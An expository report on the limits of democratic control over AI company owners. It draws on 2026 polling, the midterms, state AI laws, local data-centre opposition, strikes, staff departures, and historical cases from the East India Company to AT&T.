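Support among middle-income people predicted government policy when Gilens and Page considered it alone, but its effect almost vanished when they added support among the affluent and interest groups to the same statistical model. In that model, moving from the lowest to the highest support among the affluent raised a proposal's predicted chance of adoption by 76 percentage points. The same move raised it by 56 points for interest groups and by 3 points for middle-income people, and the last figure was too small to distinguish from zero. Policy was also slow to change regardless of who wanted the change. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only 43% of the time.

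Critics replied that the affluent and the middle mostly want the same things. Support in the two groups was highly correlated (0.78), so the model's estimates of each group's separate influence depended on the fairly few questions on which they differed much. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 questions, about 90% of the total. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) noted that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and used simulated data to argue that the method understates the middle's influence.

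Gilens and Page answered that counting majorities ignores how much groups disagree. If 51% of one group and 49% of the other favour a tax cut, the groups are on opposite sides but barely disagree. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens had looked separately at questions where support differed by at least 10 points, and found that policy still followed the preferences of the affluent but had almost no relation to those of middle-income people. Both camps accept that middle-income people often get the policies they favour, but still dispute how much influence those people have apart from agreeing with richer people.

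Neither camp studied anyone like the owners of AI. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to what a well-paid engineer makes than a founder. People with that income may not differ much from everyone else in their views on AI. Heavy users of AI are more likely to be well off, and 63% of them said in an Annenberg survey that the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users.

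The finding about interest groups is more relevant to owners, and the critics' main objection is weaker for it because the groups' positions were almost uncorrelated with those of average citizens. But pollsters mostly ask about proposals already in the news, so the 1,779 questions probably include few of the quiet decisions Culpepper studied.

### How many people would vote on AI

Majorities are largest when pollsters ask only for an opinion. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of adults thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. AP-NORC, the polling centre that ran the survey, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

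The numbers are lower when people are asked about AI alongside other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports a survey in which registered voters rated how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, while 84% said the same of the economy. AI was very important to 54% of those supporting Democratic candidates and 34% of those supporting Republicans. Respondents could call all 16 issues very important, so they didn't have to choose between AI and other issues.

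In a poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, only 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, compared with 60% who named inflation and the cost of living (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). In CNN's exit poll, which reported a single top concern for each voter, 39% named the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, and the rest named healthcare, foreign policy or crime (The Blaze, 2026, *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters*). Those six shares add up to 100%, so AI was probably not on the list.

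About two-thirds of Americans are worried about AI, while between 16% and 44% consider it politically important, depending on how much the question forces them to choose. The lower figure is rising fast, up from 7% in Navigator's December 2025 survey. Support for regulation rose much less, from 65% in Annenberg's February and March survey to 68% in the summer, which could be due to chance.

Voters may also be thinking of AI when they name another issue. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), half of the 10,548 adults surveyed said data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January. Someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill may tell a pollster that the cost of living matters most. In the state elections of November 2025, several Democrats had already called for data-centre companies to pay more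 for their own energy. Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

But neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported in September that Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Voters who want AI regulated but can't tell which party would do it have no obvious way to vote for regulation.

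### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Several winners had campaigned against data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) names Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio by 50% to 45%, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) adds four winning House candidates: Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin, and Paige Cognetti, Bob Brooks and Bob Harvie in Pennsylvania.

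Other winners had records on AI itself. Manny Rutinel, elected to the House from Colorado, made support for state AI laws central to the campaign. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, also won a House seat. In Texas, James Talarico attacked Elon Musk for trying to buy a senator and won the Senate race by 12 points.

Lists of winners are weak evidence because they leave out candidates who campaigned on AI and lost, and because Democrats were winning in unlikely places anyway. They won nearly every statewide race in Texas, where Hinojosa's opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had turned against new data centres by August but still lost.

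Exit polls suggest more familiar causes than AI for the 2026 midterm results. Voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and most voters disapproved of President Trump's tariffs and the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026). In a poll of roughly 80,000 voters, about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The president's party has also lost House seats in almost every midterm since the Second World War, a pattern that began long before the public had opinions about chatbots.

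Some survey evidence connects AI to the midterm results. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed data centres in their communities, 48% intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents still leaned more towards Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

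The cause could run the other way, though. Trump was the best-known supporter of data centres, so people who had soured on him may have soured on data centres too. And many people who dislike AI did not base their vote on it. NDTV Profit cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. The tables in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) imply that about 54% voted for Democrats. Even if every Democratic voter thought AI would do more harm than good, roughly one voter in eight thought the same and voted for somebody else.

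AI may well have added to the Democrats' margins, but these polls can't show that it decided any race. Politicians don't need that proof to change their behaviour. Between mid-August and mid-October, campaigns ran hundreds of advertisements attacking data centres, and each party accused the other of serving the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

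The new majority can investigate owners straight away, because a committee majority can demand documents and testimony without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. Democrats had 54 Senate seats by ABC News' count the morning after the vote. Miller and colleagues report that, after the vote, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas Democrats would print.

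Some of the winners are also asking for only modest regulation. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI, promised rules for chatbots and federal "transparency, accountability, and technical standards", according to NDTV Profit. California and New York have already passed transparency laws, after starting with more ambitious bills.

### What California and New York passed

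In 2024 Wiener, then a state senator, got a bill, SB 1047, through California's legislature. It would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without regard to how people used them.

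Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, began in early 2025 with little more than protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. That summer, after a group of experts Newsom had convened recommended more transparency, Wiener added requirements for developers, including yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The final version left out the audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

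SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

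New York's RAISE Act lost provisions twice. Alex Bores's first draft required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers. In June 2025, the legislature passed a version that dropped both but kept a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and rewrite the act to resemble California's law. The rewritten law takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

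| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30%, for violations causing serious harm | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

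The fine for a first violation of SB 1047 could have reached $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, a hundred times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

Culpepper's argument fits this history fairly well. Hochul settled the terms in the same month that Navigator found only 7% of Americans named AI as a priority, and few voters anywhere pay attention to audit clauses. But lobbying may not explain every cut. Newsom's experts favoured transparency on its merits, and companies working in both states can reasonably want the same rules in each.

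Californian law now limits the owners' freedom somewhat by requiring their companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Most of the large developers had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, so that requirement changed little for them. The requirement to follow the framework constrains them more, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. However, each company still writes its own framework and can weaken it later, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

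The fines hardly affect profit. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million of revenue about every 13 minutes. Neither law changes who controls a company or limits what owners spend on lobbying or elections. The incident reports might eventually reduce owners' political influence, since officials would depend less on the companies' lobbyists to learn what had gone wrong.

Enforcement depends on the states' attorneys general. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied it. Only California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, so the group could not take OpenAI to court over the accusation.

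## What protest, strikes and local opposition can stop

People who can't take an AI company to court can still refuse it something it needs. Workers can stop working, customers can stop paying, officials can withhold a permit, and the people who normally carry out the company's orders can disobey. These refusals hurt the company, while a march by itself does it almost no harm. The political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of protest on this kind of refusal in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), arguing that even dictators depend on the cooperation of the people they rule.

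AI owners depend on customers, researchers and local boards. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so a boycott would have to reach subscribers and businesses to cost OpenAI much revenue. A small number of researchers build the models, and any rival would gladly hire them. Each new data centre needs land, water, electricity and permits. Many of the permits come from local boards that answer to a few thousand voters and whose members cannot filibuster.

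### Campaigns against governments

The best-known evidence on mass refusal is in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as a success only if its full aim was met within a year of its peak and the campaign helped bring that about. Campaigns classified as mainly nonviolent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for mainly violent ones.

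Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the greater success of nonviolent campaigns mainly to their size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one, because far more people will join a strike than a guerrilla band. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to have relatives in a large crowd, which makes them hesitate to obey orders against it. But campaigns may also grow partly because they already look likely to win, which makes people more willing to join.

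Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. Activists began to treat this "3.5% rule" as a target, and in 2020 Chenoweth published a paper of "cautionary updates" to it. The paper describes the figure as a rule of thumb drawn from campaigns whose organisers were not aiming for it. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%, and two that passed it, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011 to 2014, failed. The 3.5% also refers to people who take part in a campaign, so it cannot be compared with the 68% of Americans who tell pollsters they want more AI regulation.

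Nonviolent campaigns also succeed less often than they used to. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth put their success rate at 65% in the 1990s and below 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8%. Recent movements have been smaller at their peak and have relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation. Governments have also become better at dividing and outlasting them.

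Chenoweth and Stephan's results apply only partly to companies, so their success rates are weak evidence about the chances of a campaign against a data centre. A company can be harder to defeat than a government because it can call the police, whereas a government facing an uprising needs its own soldiers to obey. A developer can also try the next county. But protesters usually ask much less of a company than of a dictator, and a company can give up one building site and carry on.

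### Data centres blocked and built

Data centres are the best test of what opposition can stop, because local people can often withhold a permit and anyone can see whether the building goes up. The opposition has grown quickly. *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports 843 opposition groups, in every state except Hawaii, and 142 protests on one weekend in July.

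Several organisations try to measure how local opposition affects data centre projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only those that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives figures from the research firm Relae, which counts projects that community pushback stopped. Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* cites Bloomberg's total for 2025.

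| Source | Period | Counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, via Northeastern University | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via Tom's Hardware | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | $260 billion |
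| Relae, via McLaren | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

These totals differ, and adding them would count some projects twice. For July to September, Heatmap News reports about $130 billion in cancellations, twice Relae's figure, and considers its own total too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Of the 16 projects Relae counted, local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap News also found that developers eventually cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026.

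Meanwhile, developers were building faster than ever. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to record when foundations and steel go in. By its count, developers started 38 gigawatts of capacity in the latest 12 months, twice as much as in the 12 months before. Data centres now under construction will use 58 gigawatts, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. (New York City's demand peaks at about 10.)

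New starts fell from a record 11.7 gigawatts in April to June to 8.4 in July to September, and the number of buildings started fell from 96 to 65. But developers started 4.6 gigawatts in October alone, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three very large buildings made up 1.6 gigawatts of that. If developers had started those three a month earlier, the 28% fall between the two quarters would have been 14%, so it is too soon to call this a lasting slowdown.

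Cleanview estimates that the data centres started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, roughly four times the value of the cancellations counted by Heatmap News. Even this comparison may overstate what opponents achieved, because companies announce far more projects than they build, and some of the cancelled ones would never have been built anyway. Shortages of electricity and grid equipment also contribute to delays. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate that, for all these reasons together, between 30% and 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be late or might never open.

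### How Saline Township lost

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,200 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre that the developer Related Digital wanted to build for Oracle and OpenAI. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, accusing the township of "exclusionary zoning", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. Michigan law bars local governments from completely banning a lawful use of land for which there is a demonstrated need.

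The township's lawyer told residents that the plaintiffs might add a claim for damages, and that another Michigan township had recently lost a zoning dispute and faced a $50 million bill (Planet Detroit, 2025). The lawyer said such an outcome was rare but possible. For Saline, $50 million would have been about $22,000 per resident.

The board settled, and a judgment filed on October 15 allowed the project to go ahead and required Related Digital to pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million into a community fund, according to Planet Detroit. Residents tried to reopen the deal, but a zoning vote in January 2026 blocked a referendum, ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) reports. A judge then refused to let a neighbour, Kathryn Haushalter, intervene in the settlement. Michigan's attorney general,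 Dana Nessel, appealed against the regulator's fast-tracked approval of the power contracts, but the appeal didn't delay construction. Builders started the first building in May, the second in June and the third in October. The third was one of the three buildings that raised October's national total.

Opponents did get better terms. Oracle wanted a 12-year tax break based on a $43 billion valuation. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) reports that the township used the settlement's figure of $4.8 billion, which made the tax break much smaller. The township also secured the right to reclaim the money if the developer breaks its promises. The $14 million in settlement payments is less than 0.1% of the $16 billion project cost reported in WVPE's *Company leaders optimistic “responsible development” of Saline data center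 will set example* (2026). Because valuations of this one site range from $4.8 billion to $43 billion, the trackers' dollar totals are best treated as rough.

The fight may have helped the next community more than it helped Saline. When Google sought power for a data centre in Van Buren Township, Michigan's regulator held a full contested hearing, the first for a data centre of this size. Google must pay for at least 80% of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026). Nessel had asked for 90%. If Google leaves early, it must still cover at least 15 years of those minimum charges. These rules protect other customers from paying for unneeded power plants, but they don't stop Google from building.

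Winning a vote may not keep developers away either. In August 2026, voters in Augusta Township, also in Michigan, rejected rezoning for a data centre. By December, the developer of Google's Van Buren project was exploring a site there, according to *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project* (Allnutt, 2026).

### New York's pause and the November ballots

A state has more lawyers and money than a township, and it can close far more land to developers at once. On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centres, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill covered any new data centre with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. It also contained permanent rules, including a separate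 electricity rate for data centres and a requirement that they use 90% renewable energy by 2040, according to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order on July 14 instead of signing the bill. It stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the pause lasts until another department finishes studying how data centres affect the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

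The order exempts developers whose state applications were already complete, and data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. It doesn't cover local permits, according to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, so developers can keep collecting them while they wait. A 40-megawatt data centre can go ahead as before. The order constrains larger projects, but only temporarily. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state* (2026), although many such projects are never built.

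Maine nearly acted first when its legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres in the spring. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it to save a $550 million plan to turn a closed paper mill into a data centre, according to Fortune (2026). Mills supported a pause in principle and signed a law denying data centres state tax incentives. But a single investment in one town was enough to keep the whole state open to them, much as Lindblom's account of structural power would predict.

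On November 3, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states, and early counts showed voters siding against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures ranged from outright bans to non-binding advisory votes, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, which counted 47 measures, found that 77% of about 266,000 votes favoured restrictions (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*). The margin was large, but the electorate was small and lived in places where people had already organised to get the question on the ballot.

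The elections for governor may matter more. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41% of the country's planned data-centre capacity. Most of the promises would affect only projects that developers have not started.

### Whether construction stops or moves

Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist quoted by Northeastern University, says, "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate." An Australian case shows how easily a developer might find another site. Quantum DC suspended a 1,200-megawatt project in the hills near Adelaide after residents sent it 432 questions and held their own protest meetings. A councillor in another part of the state then said he would propose offering the company a site there for the jobs, according to Infobae's *Una empresa frenó su centro de datos de IA en Australia*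 (2026).

The American totals are consistent with Aldrich's view. Cancellations rose from 6 in 2024 to 25 in 2025 and kept rising in 2026, while construction starts doubled. But starts might have grown faster without opposition. Measuring relocation properly would require tracking each cancelled project's customer to its next site, and national totals don't include that information.

Moving also becomes harder as more places refuse. Opposition has spread well beyond the United States, and in November more than 100 groups held two days of protests across 15 European countries, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. Even when a local moratorium is temporary, the differing local rules that follow add time and expense, E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* reports. Developers are responding with more lawsuits like the one in Saline, and TechRadar's *$130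 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that they are already winning some.

Delay hurts some owners more than others. A company that already runs many data centres can keep using them, and they become more valuable if nobody else can build. A younger rival that needs its first large site may lose a critical year. A long national moratorium could therefore slow the whole industry while strengthening its largest owners.

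### The Hollywood writers' strike

Screenwriters have won the clearest labour victory over AI so far. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America began a 148-day strike on May 2, 2023. When they first asked for limits on AI, the studios offered only an annual meeting to discuss new technology. Actors also went on strike in July, which shut down most of the remaining scripted production.

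Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't treat AI-generated text as literary material or source material. This matters because a writer who adapts source material can receive a smaller fee and a lesser credit than one who writes an original script. A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text must say so. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it.

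The contract left open whether anyone may train AI on the writers' scripts, and the guild only reserved its right to object. In December 2024 the guild urged the studios to sue companies that had done so. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, to protect their own characters. The contract also didn't guarantee jobs. By the guild's count, television writing jobs fell 42% in the 2023–24 season, mostly because of the strike and studio cutbacks after years of overspending. The terms lasted three years, so writers had to bargain over them again in 2026.

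The writers won because studios had no other way to get scripts, but better AI could give them one. The strike was also against the studios, which buy AI, rather than the companies that make it, so OpenAI and its rivals lost at most part of one market. A strike would have to involve an AI owner's own workers, or the people who build and power its data centres, to put direct pressure on that owner.

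### AI companies' own staff

Employees of AI companies have successfully threatened to quit, though not always to restrain the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose purpose was to keep the company in check, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The threat was credible because nearly all of them made it together and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

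In 2018, thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work, much as many data centres move elsewhere after local opposition. Google dropped its promise in 2025.

Most of the departures in autumn 2026 were individual. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention. David Robinson, who had led the team writing OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive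 information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

These departures don't seem to have reversed any decisions. OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls, but it may have been doing so already. Both companies released new leading models in November, and investors still bought Anthropic's shares. A company can replace one researcher who leaves, and the departure also removes someone who would have objected from inside. The three dismissed researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

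Staff pressure had a more visible effect on political money. The outcry at OpenAI led Brockman to withhold his second $25 million from the super PAC Leading the Future. Employees of several AI companies have also formed the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations to campaign for stronger oversight. Brookings notes that its budget is far smaller than the super PAC's, so persuading one executive to keep his money probably narrowed the gap more than the alliance's own fundraising could have.

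## How democracies have constrained powerful owners before

AI owners have mostly lost building sites, contracts or donations under the pressures described so far. Governments have taken much more from earlier owners, including whole lines of business, most of the income from a fortune and the right to govern India. Six confrontations between the 1770s and the 2010s give some idea of how long this takes and how much the owners really lose.

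### The English East India Company

In 1772 the East India Company collected the taxes of Bengal, commanded its own army and held the legal monopoly on British trade with Asia. Its shareholders elected the directors in London, and many members of Parliament were shareholders.

A famine in Bengal in 1769–70 killed at least a million people, and perhaps several times that, while the East India Company went on collecting taxes. Parliament passed no law in response to the famine, but it acted after a credit crisis in 1772, when the company could not pay its debts and asked for a loan of £1.4 million. The loan came with the Regulating Act of 1773, which capped the dividend, put a governor-general in charge in Bengal and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. Ministers got real control over how the company governed only 12 years after the crisis, through Pitt's India Act of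 1784. The act created a Board of Control, a committee of up to six of the king's advisers who could rewrite the company's orders to India.

Merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and Bristol campaigned against the East India Company's monopoly, and Parliament opened the India trade to them in 1813 and the China trade in 1833. The Crown took over the company's territories in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857.

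Over 86 years the East India Company lost its freedom to act as it chose, its trading profits, its control of India and its influence in Parliament. Its shareholders did much better. In 1833 Parliament guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year for 40 years, paid from Indian taxes. When Parliament dissolved the company in 1874, shareholders received £200 for every £100 of stock. Only a few per cent of Britain's population could vote in 1784, so the case is better evidence of what a parliament can do to a company than of what voters can do.

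### Standard Oil

By 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil, partly because it had made railways give it secret discounts that its rivals could not get. Ohio's attorney general sued in 1890, and two years later the state's highest court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust, through which nine trustees ran some 40 companies. The owners eventually reorganised under a New Jersey law that let one company hold shares in others, and carried on much as before.

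In 1902, the journalist Ida Tarbell began a 19-part history in *McClure's Magazine* that turned Standard Oil's methods into a national scandal. Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in 1903 to investigate companies, and the bureau's 1906 report documented the railway discounts. The federal government sued that November under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which bans monopolisation. On May 15, 1911, 21 years after Ohio's suit, the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into more than 30 companies.

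Each shareholder received a proportional stake in every successor company. Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of the parent, so he now owned about a quarter of each successor. In *Titan* (1998), the biographer Ron Chernow estimates that Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913. Demand for petrol was rising as more people bought cars, so the shares would probably have gained anyway. But the break-up also let investors see for the first time how much the separate businesses earned.

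The managers at Standard Oil's headquarters lost the power to run the industry as one company, but the Rockefeller family's influence faded much more slowly. In 1929 Rockefeller's son removed the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, one of the largest successor companies, by winning a shareholder vote.

### The electricity holding companies

A holding company makes its money by owning shares in other companies. In the 1920s, a few holding companies bought most of America's electricity supply. In 1932, 13 groups controlled three-quarters of the privately owned utility industry, and the three largest controlled about 45%, according to *The Force of the Public Utility Holding Act Has Been Greatly Reduced* (Staats, 1977), a review by Congress's audit office.

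The owners gained control of companies with very little of their own money by stacking holding companies in a pyramid. Suppose an electricity company has $100 million in assets and has raised three-quarters of that by selling bonds and non-voting shares. Its voting shares are worth $25 million, so anyone with slightly more than $12.5 million can control it. A holding company can buy that stake and raise three-quarters of the price by selling its own bonds and non-voting shares. Its voting shares are then worth about $3.1 million, and half of those cost about $1.6 million. Each holding company divides the cost of control by eight, so adding a second on top of the first reduces it to about $200,000, or 0.2% of the electricity company's assets.

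Some pyramids of electric utility holding companies had ten layers, according to the Energy Information Administration's *The Changing Structure of the Electric Power Industry*. In 1931, the people who controlled five of these systems held common stock worth less than 1% of the assets, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. Holding companies also sold services to their own subsidiaries, sometimes at profits of 50% to more than 300% of cost, and households paid for this in their electricity bills. State regulators could do little about a parent company in another state. The SEC later enforced the law against these pyramids.

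Holding-company pyramids built on debt collapse easily, because they owe interest whether or not the utilities at the bottom earn anything. From 1929 to 1936, 53 holding companies went bankrupt. The best-known failure was Samuel Insull's group, which operated in 32 states.

In 1928, before the stock market crashed, the Senate ordered a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into utilities, and the results filled 101 volumes. This evidence allowed Congress to move quickly once it had a bill, and it passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in less than seven months of 1935. The industry fought the clause that broke up pyramids of holding companies, which it called the "death sentence". Senate investigators found that utilities had paid for thousands of telegrams to Congress, many in the names of people who had never agreed to send them. The House voted to regulate the holding companies without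 breaking them up, but the final compromise kept most of the clause.

The Act required each large interstate holding company to shrink, with some exceptions, to a single connected system in one region. It also required each company to remove unnecessary corporate layers and any unfair distribution of votes among its shareholders, and it restricted the companies' political activity. A similar rule on votes today would threaten Anthropic's Class F share and the extra votes that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold.

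The companies went to court, but the Supreme Court upheld their duty to register in 1938 and, in 1946, the government's power to break them up. Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013) conclude in *The Great Pyramids of America* that court challenges stalled the Act until about 1940, 12 years after the Senate ordered its inquiry. By 1950 the reorganisation was almost complete.

Kandel and colleagues found that pyramids in industries the Act did not cover had also mostly disappeared by 1950. They think several reforms worked together, including a new tax on dividends that one company paid to another. Because the tax applied at every layer, a 10% rate would leave 59% of a dividend that had passed through five companies. A parent could avoid the tax by owning more than 85% of a subsidiary, but then it needed far more of its own money to control the same business. Securities laws may also have helped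 by making it harder for insiders to take money out of the companies they controlled, although the evidence for that is weaker.

The Act grew weaker long before Congress repealed it. Staats found that the SEC had more than 200 people working on it at the peak in the 1940s, but only 15 to 20 professional staff in 1976. By then the SEC had exempted all but 14 of the slightly more than 100 holding-company systems the Act could have covered. One company that the SEC ordered to sell its gas business in 1967 still had not done so ten years later. Barbash (1995), in *The Regulation of Public Utility Holding Companies*, told a House hearing that the SEC had asked Congress to repeal the Act in the early 1980s, arguing that it had achieved its purpose and that other rules now did most of the same things. Congress repealed it in 2005 and replaced it with a narrower law, according to the Congressional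 Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*.

### AT&T

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) kept its monopoly for 70 years after its first serious conflict with the government. In 1913 it owned most of the country's telephones, the only national long-distance network and a controlling stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company. Independent telephone companies complained that AT&T was buying them and refusing to connect their calls. To avoid an antitrust case, AT&T promised to sell Western Union, connect the independents to its long-distance lines and stop buying competitors without approval, and the government left the rest of the company alone.

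AT&T was one of the few important corporate pyramids to survive the reforms of the 1930s and 1940s, as Kandel and colleagues note. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate it from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military work, took the company's side. According to a memo by AT&T's general counsel, which a House committee later published, the attorney general suggested in 1953 that the company look for practices it could give up without really hurting its business. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license nearly 8,000 patents, mostly free of charge, and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications, which kept it from selling computers.

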